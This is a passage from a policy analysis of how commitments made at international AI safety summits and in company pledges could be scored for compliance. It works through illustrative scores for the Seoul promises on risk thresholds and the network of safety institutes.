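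The number of promises fell as the number of signatories rose, but five texts are too few to establish that one caused the other. Larger groups find it harder to agree on firm wording, yet the Seoul ministers made more than twice as many promises as the Bletchley signatories, with a group of nearly the same size. China's absence from the Seoul texts may have made agreement easier. Each host also chose a different agenda.

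### Wording that gets in the way

The most common obstacle to scoring is a verb that describes what governments think. Governments "acknowledge" a risk or "take note" of a charter by agreeing the text, so there is no later conduct to score. The New Delhi Declaration uses "take note" six times.

Some passages use strong enough wording but don't identify who has to act. The Seoul ministers wrote that it is "imperative to guard against the full spectrum of AI risks". "Imperative" is as forceful as "must", which the manual accepts, but the statement could apply to governments, companies or everyone. The New Delhi preamble similarly "calls for further international cooperation" without naming who should cooperate.

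Of the 25 promises that pass, only the plan on risk thresholds has a deadline, the start of the Paris summit, and none has a numerical target. Several promise an increase without giving a baseline. The Bletchley signatories will "intensify" their cooperation and the Seoul ministers will enhance "the availability of AI-related resources", but neither group recorded how much there was already. An analyst can choose a baseline, such as spending in the year before the summit, but the score then depends partly on that choice.

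Signatories have also left their main terms undefined. The Bletchley signatories promised to support an "internationally inclusive" network, and the Paris participants wanted AI to be "human rights based, human-centric, ethical, safe, secure and trustworthy". Analysts might disagree about whether a network of 20 rich countries is inclusive enough. "Safe" is even harder to score, because governments disagree about which harms matter most and how much risk is acceptable.

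The Bletchley Declaration defines frontier AI as models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models", but three years later it isn't clear what "today" means. If it means November 2023, many small and cheap models now qualify as frontier AI, but if it means the current date, only the latest few do. A government that funded safety research on an older model would be keeping its Bletchley promise only under the first reading.

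Escape clauses let governments decide how much a promise requires. The Bletchley Declaration contains "as appropriate" three times and "where appropriate" twice. In the most important of these passages, the signatories cooperate to "identify, understand and as appropriate act" on frontier risks. A government that studied the risks for three years without acting on them could argue that action had not yet been appropriate. The Seoul ministers attached the same words to sharing datasets. The New Delhi endorsers will foster understanding only "while respecting national sovereignty".

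An analyst can still score a promise with an escape clause by treating the firm part as the minimum. For the Bletchley example, a guideline could require evidence that a government had worked with others to identify and understand the risks, and ignore whether it acted on them. This would be workable, but it would leave out action, which is the part most readers care about.

The last obstacle is that governments mention some initiatives without joining them. The New Delhi endorsers take note of a "voluntary and non-binding" Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI but do not say they will follow it. In Paris, unnamed founders launched the public interest platform, and everyone else signed a statement describing it. The word "voluntary" appears ten times in the New Delhi Declaration and never in the Bletchley Declaration, although neither text has legal force. Such initiatives might still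 achieve a great deal, but to score them, an analyst would need a separate list of the governments that joined and what they promised when joining.

### Does a declaration need commitments?

A diplomat could reply that counting commitments is the wrong way to judge the declarations. The UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) states that the hosts called the meeting "to identify next steps", and describes the Declaration as recognising a shared consensus on AI's opportunities and risks. On that account, the most important sentence at Bletchley was the one on the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models. It fails every test for a commitment, but the United States and China had both agreed to it, and any government that later wanted to discuss catastrophic risk could point to their signatures.

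*What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, lists three ambitions for the summit series: to build scientific knowledge and consensus about frontier risks, to give companies somewhere to present their safety frameworks, and to work towards international cooperation across geopolitical divides. Governments could achieve much of this without making any commitment that a coder would count. The summits have produced a regular scientific report and a safety pledge by companies. Velasco and colleagues call that pledge, rather than either of the government texts, the key outcome of the Seoul summit.

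Toronto's researchers also accept that summits do more than make commitments. Their manual lists six functions on which to judge a G7 or G20 summit: leaders can gain politically at home, deliberate with one another, set directions, make decisions, deliver on them and develop global governance. Commitments measure only the decisions, so a summit that produced no commitments could still do well at deliberation and direction-setting.

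Weak wording may also keep rival countries involved. The United States refused to sign in Paris but endorsed the softer New Delhi text. At New Delhi, the White House technology adviser Michael Kratsios repeated that his government "totally" rejected global governance of AI. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* suggests that the endorsement might nonetheless show some openness to voluntary cooperation. Conversely, China signed the Bletchley Declaration but neither of the Seoul texts, which contain the most promises. Brookings' *The Bletchley Park process could be a building block for global cooperation* finds the reason unclear but suggests that China may have been wary of a Western-centred approach, which would have little to do with how firm the wording was.

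Others see only decline, and Digital Watch's *The New Delhi AI Summit between inclusion and fragmentation* describes the Declaration's cautious phrasing as "a retreat from even modest collective ambition". The coding supports this description of the text, but it can't show whether American and Chinese support justified the retreat. That depends on what governments do with a forum that includes both countries.

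The argument that declarations are useful because they set the agenda for later summits is strongest for Bletchley. Its signatories asked for research cooperation and a shared scientific understanding of the risks, and six months later ministers in Seoul were planning joint testing guidelines and further reports. The argument is weaker for Seoul, where ministers put risk thresholds on the agenda, because the participants in Paris left them out.

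Governments also weaken this defence by describing their texts as more than an agenda. The British government announced in Seoul that nations had made a commitment, and the Paris participants looked forward to occasions "to follow up on our commitments". Governments that use the word to win favourable headlines have little ground to object when someone checks whether they kept those commitments.

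It is too early to judge the New Delhi declaration. Its endorsers looked forward to "translating these aspirations into concrete actions", so the Geneva summit in June 2027 will be the first real test of their agenda. By then, it should be possible to see how many of the 92 endorsers have joined the charter, the scientific network or any of the other initiatives they noted.

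## What else makes AI pledges hard to score?

Even if diplomats specified in every AI pledge exactly who would do what and by when, analysts would still have trouble scoring the pledges, partly because of who signs them and partly because much of the relevant work is secret. Climate, trade and arms-control monitors have faced most of these difficulties, and some of their solutions would work for AI.

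### Signatories come and go

The G7's average scores cover the same members each year. AI summits gain and lose signatories, so an average can rise even if no government has behaved better. In this made-up example, only countries A and B sign at both summits:

| Country | First summit | Second summit |
|---|---|---|
| A | +1 | +1 |
| B | +1 | 0 |
| C | −1 | Did not sign |
| D | −1 | Did not sign |
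| E | Did not sign | +1 |
| Average | 0 (50%) | +0.67 (83%) |

The average rose by 33 percentage points, even though A did the same as before and B did worse. The average for those two countries alone fell from 100% to 75%.

C and D also avoid a bad score by not signing. A government that expects to break a promise can protect its record this way, so an auditor should print "did not sign" next to the scores.

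One way to handle changes in signatories between summits is to compare only governments that signed every text being compared. Across all four AI summits, this would exclude the United States, the United Kingdom and China. Comparing two summits at a time keeps more governments, since the United States and the United Kingdom signed at both Bletchley and Seoul, and China signed at both Paris and New Delhi.

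The World Trade Organization avoids the problem because each member negotiates its own list of maximum tariffs when it joins, so anyone can check whether a country has exceeded its limits without calculating an average. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) still reports on North Korea, although the country announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. The climate stocktake has no such remedy, and its projected emissions cuts shrank when the United States left the Paris Agreement.

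### When companies sign

The Toronto method scores governments, but other researchers have scored companies directly.

In 2023 the Biden administration obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangerous abilities and to protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and answered them for all 16 companies, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. The average score was 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

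Two of the researchers answered all 480 questions separately before comparing their answers. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%. The G7 and G20 Research Groups do not seem to have published a similar check. Just over half of the final answers were "yes", so two people guessing in that proportion would agree about 50% of the time. That makes Cohen's kappa about 0.51, which statisticians usually call moderate agreement. Yes-or-no questions should be easier to answer consistently than the G7's three-point scale, so Toronto's analysts probably don't agree much more often.

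The paper also shows how much one company's score can affect an average. It gives the average score for protecting model weights as 17% in one place and 23% in another. The whole difference comes from Palantir, a data analysis company, which the text lists at 0% and the table at 100%.

Companies that signed in the first round, in July 2023, averaged 69%, while those that signed in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' existing business practices fitted the promises better. If so, the scores partly measure what companies were already doing.

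The companies that signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul were supposed to publish their safety frameworks before the Paris summit in February 2025. The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog nonprofit, graded the 16 original signatories shortly after that deadline and found that ten had not publicly fulfilled every part of the pledge. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (ITU, 2025), from the United Nations telecommunications agency, divides those ten into four that partly complied and six that fell short. On the G7 scale, six scores of +1, four of 0 and six of −1 would give an average of 50%.

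The Midas Project's letter grades were harsher. Six companies received an F, and the highest grade was a B−, for Anthropic, even though some companies had fulfilled every part of the pledge. The grades must therefore also reflect how good the frameworks were. The Midas Project criticised the risk thresholds in every framework as vague.

More companies joined later, and by November 2025 eight of the 20 signatories had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Two of the eight are harder to classify. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, notes in its list *Frontier AI Safety Policies* that IBM had summarised its existing practices and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. Neither document deals with severe risks from frontier models, so an analyst would have to choose between 0 and −1.

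A company can also keep a promise to publish a safety framework by publishing a weak one. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. All 12 companies had published what they promised, but their frameworks fell far short of the standards in older high-risk industries. A company that matched the best of the 12 frameworks on each criterion would have scored 54%.

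Climate researchers have found a similar gap between plans and action. Solutions for Our Climate's *Six of 11 Korean shipping companies publish net-zero roadmaps* (2025) reports that none of the 11 companies said it was using alternative fuels. The companies would score 55% if a scorecard counted roadmaps, but 0% if it counted reported use of alternative fuels.

Trade and arms-control agreements mostly deal with companies through governments. The WTO's rules and the Chemical Weapons Convention both bind governments. The convention requires each government to declare certain chemical plants and to pass laws that apply to its companies. International inspectors then visit some of the declared plants. If a company breaks the rules, its government is accountable.

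### The Paris Call of November 2026

On 9 November 2026, the French president, Emmanuel Macron, hosted a meeting at which governments and companies signed the same text, the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It is separate from the AI summit series and from the statement that governments signed in Paris in 2025. According to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026), the American treasury secretary took part in the meeting, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

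An auditor would first have to settle who signed. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, ten companies and four civil society groups, and is open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but omits the Japanese company Sakana AI and all four civil society groups. The wording also differs, because the Dutch copy and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian copy does not.

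The text gives some duties to everyone and others only to governments or developers. These are the main ones:

| Who promises | What they promise |
|---|---|
| Governments, researchers and developers | Establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks |
| All signatories | Publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations in a standard format |
| All signatories | "Ensure strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise |
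| Developers | Disclose their models' capabilities, limits and known risks, and be able to shut models down |
| Governments | Offer confidential channels for whistleblowers |

The whistleblower promise is the easiest to score for governments, because an analyst can check whether there is a reporting channel and legal protection against retaliation. Developers' promise to disclose known risks is similarly clear about who has to act.

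The promise of "strict compliance" is much harder to score. If a company breaks a safety standard and a regulator fines it, the company has failed to comply, but its government has enforced the standard. An analyst would therefore need two guidelines for the same sentence, one for companies and one for governments. The governments that signed also have limited authority over Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI, which have their headquarters in the United States, a country that did not sign. They can regulate what those companies sell in their countries, but they have much less control over how the companies train their models.

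CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the Paris Call was too weak, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared risk limits. It also has no deadlines. Still, it separates companies' duties from governments' more clearly than the AI summit declarations do, which would help anyone scoring it.

### Most governments have no leading developer

The 16 companies that originally signed the Seoul commitments were headquartered in only six countries, and nine of the 16 were American. More than 80 of the countries that endorsed the New Delhi Declaration therefore had none of these headquarters. Those governments can fund research or train civil servants, but they can do little to keep a promise to make developers test their models.

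Suppose ten governments promise to ensure that developers based in their countries test new models before release. Only two have such developers, and neither does anything to ensure testing. The analyst could give the other eight +1, because nobody in those countries released an untested model. The average would then be +0.6, or 80%. If the analyst left those eight out as "not applicable", the average would be −1, or 0%. Leaving them out is better here, because both governments that had developers to oversee failed to keep the promise.

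Wang and colleagues had the same problem when scoring companies. The highest average score, 92%, was for promises to mark AI-generated sound and images so that people can identify them. Several companies earned full marks because they did not make models that produce sound or images. The average for the eight companies that did was 84%.

Toronto's G20 scoring has a rule that members outside a named group should support those in it. Under that rule, a country with no AI developers of its own could earn credit for helping an international testing network. The guideline would have to specify this in advance, because otherwise analysts might accept a speech from a small country but expect legislation from a large one.

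Trade negotiators have adjusted commitments to each country's capacity. Under the WTO's 2013 agreement on speeding up customs procedures, each developing country decides which measures it will apply immediately, which later and which only with outside help. An analyst can then check each country against its own timetable. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty likewise gives different duties to the five countries it recognises as nuclear-weapon states and to its other parties.

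Climate analysts sometimes judge the same country by two standards. Climate Action Tracker's *South Korea* rates the country's emissions target as "almost sufficient" against what models suggest it should achieve at home, but "insufficient" against its fair share of the global effort. An AI audit could similarly report a country's basic compliance separately from whether it did as much as might be expected given its resources. But researchers disagree about what a fair share of climate action is, and there is no agreed definition of one for AI safety.

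### Evidence that nobody can publish

Wang and colleagues gave a company no credit on a question unless it had published suitable evidence, much as Toronto's analysts give −1 when they find nothing. This matters most for security, where at least ten of the 16 companies scored 0% for protecting their model weights. Some may have weak security, but others may have withheld details because describing their defences could help a thief.

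Wang and colleagues accept that full disclosure could weaken security. But for each security question, they note, at least one company had published enough to satisfy it, so the others could probably disclose more. That is a fair criticism of the companies, but a low score still isn't evidence of poor security.

A promise to share information with governments is even harder to score. The researchers gave credit only if the information was not public, so they needed public evidence of private exchanges. OpenAI and Anthropic earned the point because they had signed agreements giving the US AI Safety Institute access to their models. The agreements show that the companies had a way to share information, but outsiders cannot tell how much useful information they shared.

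Governments face the same difficulty. A safety institute may find that a model gives useful help with making a biological weapon, and publishing the details would be irresponsible. It would be inaccurate to score the government −1 because its work is secret, but a +1 based on a minister's word would be nearly worthless.

Analysts could instead mark such cases "cannot verify", leave them out of the average and report how many there are. To stop governments from using that label to avoid being scored, analysts could ask for facts that are safe to publish, such as how many models an institute tested and when. The Paris Call will help only a little, because its signatories promise to publish "non-sensitive" findings and presumably decide for themselves what is sensitive.

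Arms-control inspectors have the most experience with secret evidence, and the AI summits have given nobody comparable access. IAEA inspectors see information about nuclear sites that the public does not, and the agency publishes its conclusions. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a government can cover equipment or papers unrelated to an inspection, but it must make every reasonable effort to show inspectors in another way that it is complying.

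Secrecy is less of a problem for climate monitors than for those scoring AI pledges. A country with only one producer of a chemical can keep that company's emissions confidential by merging them into a larger category, and the national total stays correct. AI test results can rarely be combined into a total in this way.

### Rules that go out of date

In Seoul, companies promised not to develop or deploy models that were too risky, as judged by thresholds each company would set for itself. An analyst writing a scoring guideline in 2024 might have given +1 to any company that respected its own published thresholds.

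By July 2026 that guideline would have been a poor test, because a company that had relaxed its danger thresholds could still earn +1 by respecting the new ones. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute's latest AI Safety Index said that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development at specified danger thresholds. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that they called this "moving the goalposts".

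Companies might dispute that description because the institute campaigns for strong action against catastrophic AI risks and several of its reviewers share its concerns. They could argue, sometimes correctly, that their first thresholds were guesses about models nobody had built yet. But Stelling and colleagues found that when companies do not explain their changes, outsiders cannot easily distinguish a reasonable update from a weaker promise. An auditor should keep a copy of the original framework, score the company against it and report later changes separately.

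New uses of AI can also make a guideline too narrow. The White House commitments of 2023 called for outside experts to help test models before "major public releases". The developers that signed the Paris Call promised to be able to shut down models "including during training and internal use". A guideline that covered only tests before release would miss risks from models kept for internal use.

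Other monitors have adapted slowly to changing technology. A 1996 trade agreement removed tariffs on a list of information technology products, but governments didn't agree on a major expansion until 2015, when they added 201 products. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention first changed its lists of controlled chemicals in 2019, more than a year after attackers used a Novichok nerve agent in Salisbury, England. AI guidelines would need a review at least once a year.

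When a scoring guideline changes, new scores may not be comparable with old ones. When climate scientists improve a method for estimating emissions, governments are expected to recalculate earlier years. AI auditors could similarly score one year under both the old and new guidelines. If the average for that year was 80% under the old guidelines and 60% under the new ones, readers would know not to blame governments for the drop.

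### One law, several promises

Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI signed the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments and the Paris Call. They have also signed the ten Dumfries House Principles, drafted by the British nonprofit the Ditchley Foundation (LaCasse, *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers*, 4 December 2026). A company could publish one good safety framework and claim credit for it under several of these pledges.

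A company may also be legally required to publish its safety framework, whatever it promised in Seoul. Stelling and colleagues note that companies can use their frameworks to help show compliance with the European Union's AI Act, and that California requires large developers to publish one. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework. A company that follows its framework to avoid a fine has still kept its Seoul promise, but the summit deserves less of the credit.

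Similarly, a single law that made developers report serious accidents and have outsiders test their models could count towards promises a government made at the G7, in Seoul and in the Paris Call. Toronto's rule against counting the same money twice doesn't settle whether to count the law three times, because one law can serve several purposes at once. If it does what all three promises require, the government has kept all three. But three scores of +1 would make one law look like three achievements, so an auditor should also report how many separate actions the scores are based on.

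Anthropic has a web page that lists its commitments and what it has done on each. Wang and colleagues recommend the page as an example to other companies. It makes the overlap easy to see, but it gives only the company's own view of whether it has done enough.

The Paris Agreement has a stricter rule for emissions cuts that one country sells to another. The seller must add the tonnes back to its own account so that only the buyer counts the cut. In arms control, many Latin American countries each have a single inspection agreement with the IAEA covering both the Non-Proliferation Treaty and a regional ban on nuclear weapons. Nobody objects to the double use, because both treaties require the same inspections. Trade monitors largely avoid the question by recording each new measure without assigning it to a particular promise.

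## How would an AI summit pledge be scored from start to finish?

At the Seoul summit in May 2024, governments made two promises that should have produced visible results within months. Ministers planned to identify thresholds at which frontier AI risks would become severe, and leaders wanted to link their countries' AI safety institutes in an international network. Both promises can be scored from start to finish using Toronto's method.

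The scores below illustrate how the method works and are not a verdict on any government. The evidence comes mostly from the OECD, the network, and the British and American governments. A real assessment would also search each country's ministry publications in their original languages and invite corrections. A government that gets −1 here for lack of evidence may well have done something relevant.

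### Checking the texts and the signatories

The promise on thresholds is near the end of the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). The ministers planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify thresholds and define the capabilities that could pose severe risks. They hoped to have proposals ready for consideration before the Paris summit. The United Kingdom, the United States, Japan and Kenya all signed, and they differ enough in capacity to make a useful test.

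An analyst should work from this text, not from summaries. For example, the OECD's *Public consultation on risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* says the 27 countries "committed to setting risk thresholds". Anyone who relied on that description would look for thresholds already in force, but the ministers only planned to have proposals ready.

The network comes from the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science* (2024). In its best-known sentence, the leaders only "articulate our shared ambition" to develop a network, and the Global Governance Program does not accept "ambition" as binding. The sentence just before it is firmer. There the leaders "intend to coordinate our efforts" to define priorities and report progress, among other things, and the program does accept "intend to" as binding. Toronto's coders may combine closely linked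 consecutive sentences, so the illustration treats the two as one commitment to coordinate work on AI safety science through an international network.

Kenya did not sign the Statement of Intent, so it can't be scored on the network. Italy, which did sign, takes its place.

The monitoring period for both promises runs from 23 May 2024, the day after the Seoul summit ended, to 9 February 2025, the day before the Paris summit began. That is less than nine months, compared with about a year for most G7 commitments.

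### The plan on thresholds

The scoring guideline has to define what counts as a proposal. One option is a numerical threshold like those used in aviation. According to OECD's *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, American regulators require that the chance of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing be no more than one in a billion per flight-hour. Nobody has enough data on AI accidents to set such a figure for a frontier model, so the guideline should also accept a threshold in words. For instance, a government could propose that the risk is severe once a model can guide an untrained person through making a biological weapon.

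The ministers had already named some worrying capabilities in the statement, including help with chemical or biological weapons and the ability to evade human oversight. Repeating that list should therefore earn no credit.

| Score | What the government did in the monitoring period |
|---|---|
| +1 | Put forward a proposal, alone or with others, on both thresholds and dangerous capabilities |
| 0 | Took specific action on either subject, but without a complete proposal |
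| −1 | Took no specific action that analysts could find |

A joint proposal would count for every government that helped write it. This matters for Kenya because a country can help write a joint text without having its own AI laboratory, and the ministers acknowledged their "different domestic capacities".

Most of the public work on thresholds took place at the OECD, which surveyed experts and held a public consultation. The consultation opened on 26 July 2024, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Opened consultation on OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds*, and the OECD later extended the deadline to 1 October. By 14 November, researchers had preliminary results from 166 survey participants and 45 consultation contributors, which they presented to an expert group (OECD, 2025). The participants agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone, and that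 outsiders should be able to verify them. They had been asked how to set thresholds, though, and nobody presented a set for governments to consider.

It isn't obvious which governments should get credit for this. Digital Policy Alert's *OECD inquiry into establishing risk thresholds for advanced AI systems* lists 38 countries behind the work, including the United Kingdom, the United States and Japan, but these are just the OECD's members. Scoring by membership would give credit to Iceland, which never made the promise, and none to Kenya, which is not a member. The guideline should therefore require action by the government itself.

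**The United Kingdom scores 0.** The British AI Safety Institute and the OECD held a session on thresholds on 7 February 2025, three days before the Paris summit. The programme, OECD's *Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2025), lists speakers from Google DeepMind, Meta, a university and the nuclear industry's international agency, so the British government was working with the kinds of people the ministers had mentioned. *What Success Looks Like for the French AI Action Summit*, by Dennis, Clifford and colleagues, reports that the institute had also co-hosted a conference the previous November at which companies gave updates on their safety frameworks. But the OECD's account of the February session ends with open questions about how to measure risk and what to do when a model crosses a threshold. It says the discussions "started this urgent process", which suggests that there was no finished proposal.

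**The United States scores 0.** In November 2024 the government set up a taskforce to research and test AI models for national security risks, including chemical, biological and nuclear ones, according to a U.S. Department of Commerce fact sheet. This work is relevant to defining dangerous capabilities, but the taskforce consists of government agencies, and the ministers had promised to work with companies, civil society and academics.

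The United States already had one threshold before Seoul. President Biden's 2023 executive order set reporting requirements for models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The order can't earn credit as new action because it predates the summit. President Trump revoked it in January 2025, within the monitoring period. A score of 0 seems fairer than the −1 some analysts would give for the revocation, because the threshold determined which companies had to report and did not define a severe risk.

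**Japan scores −1.** The closest evidence comes from the OECD meeting in November, where the head of a Tokyo centre that supports the Global Partnership on AI, an international body, presented ideas for projects in 2025. One was to identify technically achievable and politically feasible "red lines" for AI. A red line is a type of threshold, but this was an idea for a future project by the Partnership, so it is weak evidence of what the Japanese government did.

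**Kenya: −1.** The documents contain no specific Kenyan action on thresholds.

The average is −0.5, or 25%. If an analyst gave the United States −1 for revoking the order, the average would fall to 13%.

The finding that no proposal was ready is more certain than the individual scores. Before the Paris summit, the think tank CFG was still urging the Seoul signatories to agree on concrete actions for the following months, "beginning with risk thresholds" (*Policy Recommendations for the AI Action Summit*). CFG would have had little reason to give that advice if a proposal had been in circulation.

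### The network of safety institutes

The leaders did not specify what the network should produce or when. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) later noted that members still had to work out the network's objectives, deliverables and timelines. The guideline therefore needs its own standard, and a reasonable one is that a government should do more than join.

| Score | What the government did in the monitoring period |
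|---|---|
| +1 | Joined the network and made a specific contribution, such as leading a test, paying for research or hosting a meeting |
| 0 | Joined, but made no specific contribution that analysts could find |
| −1 | Did not join |

The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the network during the Seoul summit, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Raimondo and U.S. Secretary of State Blinken Announce* (2024). Only what governments did after the summit counts towards the score, so the announcement does not. The network first met in San Francisco on 20 and 21 November 2024. It had ten members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

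**United States: +1.** It hosted the meeting, became the network's first chair and helped to lead its first joint test.

**United Kingdom: +1.** Its institute led the test together with the American institute and a centre in Singapore. They tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general academic knowledge, several languages, and whether it made up facts when answering from a given text. They found that small differences in method could change the results. This was the kind of coordinated scientific work the leaders had promised, but it did not cover severe risks, so it would not help either government's score on thresholds.

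The British and American governments get no credit for having institutes, because both had announced them in November 2023, six months before the promise, as TIME reported.

**Japan scores 0.** Japan was a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, and its institute published the network's *Mission Statement* (2024). The American fact sheet doesn't credit Japan with a particular test or funding. A search of Japanese sources could easily raise its score to +1.

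**Italy scores −1** because it signed the Statement of Intent but was not among the ten members. The European Union was a member, but Toronto's analysts score EU countries separately from it. Germany was in the same position as Italy.

The average is +0.25, or 63%. An analyst who mistook the network's members for the signatories would have left out Italy, which made the promise but did not join, and scored Kenya, which joined without having promised anything. Kenya would have received 0 because no contribution from it was listed in the fact sheet, and the average would have risen to 75%.

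This sample of four governments, though small, represents the whole group well. Based on the same fact sheet, Singapore would score +1 for the joint test, and Australia and South Korea would score +1 for funding research. Canada, France and the European Union would score 0, and Germany would score −1. The average for all 11 signatories is 64%.

A scorer would need to check the funding before giving credit for it. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced "more than $11 million" for research on AI-generated images, sound and text. About $4.3 million came from foundations and a fund backed by AI companies, leaving about $7 million from governments. The government total includes one year of Australia's annual spending and one of the four years South Korea promised. The American share, $3.8 million, was also for building capacity and deploying AI in poorer countries, so only part of it was for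 research. All these sums had only been announced.

### The same evidence under different rules

Another research team could accept all this evidence and still publish very different scores. Suppose it used one of three other rules.

A strict guideline would give +1 to a government that has the product named in the text, meaning a proposal on thresholds or a place in the network, and −1 to every other government.

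A lenient guideline would give +1 for any public activity on AI safety, including activity through an international body. Japan and Kenya could then earn +1 on thresholds because the network agreed on a joint statement about assessing the risks of advanced AI. According to the American fact sheet, that statement describes what makes a good risk assessment, such as being transparent and reproducible, rather than when a risk is severe. Italy could earn +1 on the network because it belongs to the European Union, which joined. The G20's 2023 promise on AI governance was scored almost as leniently.

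The third rule keeps the original guidelines but excludes governments for which analysts have no evidence, instead of scoring them −1. The manual's report template supports this exclusion.

| Illustrative scores | Original guideline | Strict | Lenient | Missing evidence left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Thresholds** | | | | |
| United Kingdom | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
| United States | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |
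| Japan | −1 | −1 | +1 | – |
| Kenya | −1 | −1 | +1 | – |
| Average | 25% | 0% | 100% | 50% |
| **Network** | | | | |
| United Kingdom | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| United States | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| Japan | 0 | +1 | +1 | 0 |
| Italy | −1 | −1 | +1 | – |
| Average | 63% | 75% | 100% | 83% |
| **All scores together** | 44% | 38% | 100% | 70% |

Depending on where the guideline sets its thresholds, the same government behavior can produce an average anywhere from 0% to 100%. Reporters could write that governments had "fully complied" with the plan or that they had completely failed, without misstating what the governments did in either case. Readers would have to look up the guideline to understand the disagreement.

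The strict guideline lowers the score on thresholds but raises the score on the network from 63% to 75%. Japan moves from 0 to +1 because the network exists and the strict guideline requires only that a government be in it. A strict reading is therefore only as demanding as the commitment's text, and it is lenient when that text names something easy to join.

Leaving out governments with missing evidence doubles the score on thresholds, because the two with the weakest records drop out. The number of unscored governments should therefore appear next to the average, because "50%, with two of four governments unscored" is much harder to misread than "50%" alone.

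The ranking of the two promises varies less between scoring rules than the percentages do. The network promise scores higher than the thresholds promise under three of the rules and ties with it under the lenient one. The higher score fits the evidence, since the network was meeting and testing a model within six months, while the work on thresholds had reached surveys and panel discussions. The lenient rule gives both promises the same score despite this difference, which is a good reason not to use it.

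### What happened after February 2025

The OECD's *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) came out in full in August 2025, six months after the monitoring period ended. According to the survey, it "remains unclear what specific thresholds would be appropriate". The experts disagreed about how to justify particular thresholds and how many there should be, but widely agreed that the amount of computing used to train a model should not be the only test of whether its risk is unacceptable. The survey is useful groundwork but not a proposal, so even a monitoring period twice as long would not have raised the strict score above 0%.

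Toronto's analysts would probably not have returned to the plan anyway. The Global Governance Program treats an old promise as a new commitment only if leaders renew or mention it at a later summit, and the Paris participants did neither. So the plan would have dropped out of the scoring just as the first results were about to appear.

The institutes also changed their names and focus. The British one became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, days after the Paris summit, and narrowed its work to serious risks such as cyberattacks and help with chemical or biological weapons. In June 2025 the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), with more emphasis on working with industry and on national security. In December 2025 the network also dropped "safety" from its name and became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,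 with the United Kingdom as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

A new name doesn't by itself break the Seoul promise. An analyst should look at the work, and the network has produced more since the monitoring period than during it. In February 2026, the British institute, AISI, published *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, which sets out eight areas where members agreed on how to test AI and five questions they had not settled. One of those questions was how much evaluators should publish when the details could help someone misuse a model.

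The network's members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first best-practice guidance, according to AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The guidance covers how to choose tests, make results comparable and find out what a model can really do. All ten original members were still in the network, and they planned to work next on testing AI agents. Canada and France, which would have scored 0 for the first period, had each published a paper on one of the open questions. The most substantial result of the Seoul promise therefore came 17 months after a Toronto-style report would have closed.

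The American record is mixed. The network's guidance builds mainly on a document from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the agency that houses CAISI, so the United States was still contributing. But *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* (Bennet, 2026) reports that CAISI's director resigned in July 2026 after three months, and that the head of NIST took over temporarily. By November the centre still had no permanent leader, had stopped publishing its research, and had staff reporting to the White House, according to *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026).

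An analyst scoring the network promise today could still credit the United States for its part in the guidance. If CAISI did not resume publishing, the analyst would probably lower the country's score from +1 to 0, because the leaders had also intended to report progress.

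## Who could run an audit, and would better drafting help?

The Seoul example needed eight scores because it covered two promises and scored four governments on each. An auditor would need 753 scores to cover all 25 promises that pass the strict test, for everyone who signed them. Volunteers wrote the Kananaskis report, which has 160 scores in 671 pages, or about four pages per score. At that length, a full AI audit would run to more than 3,000 pages.

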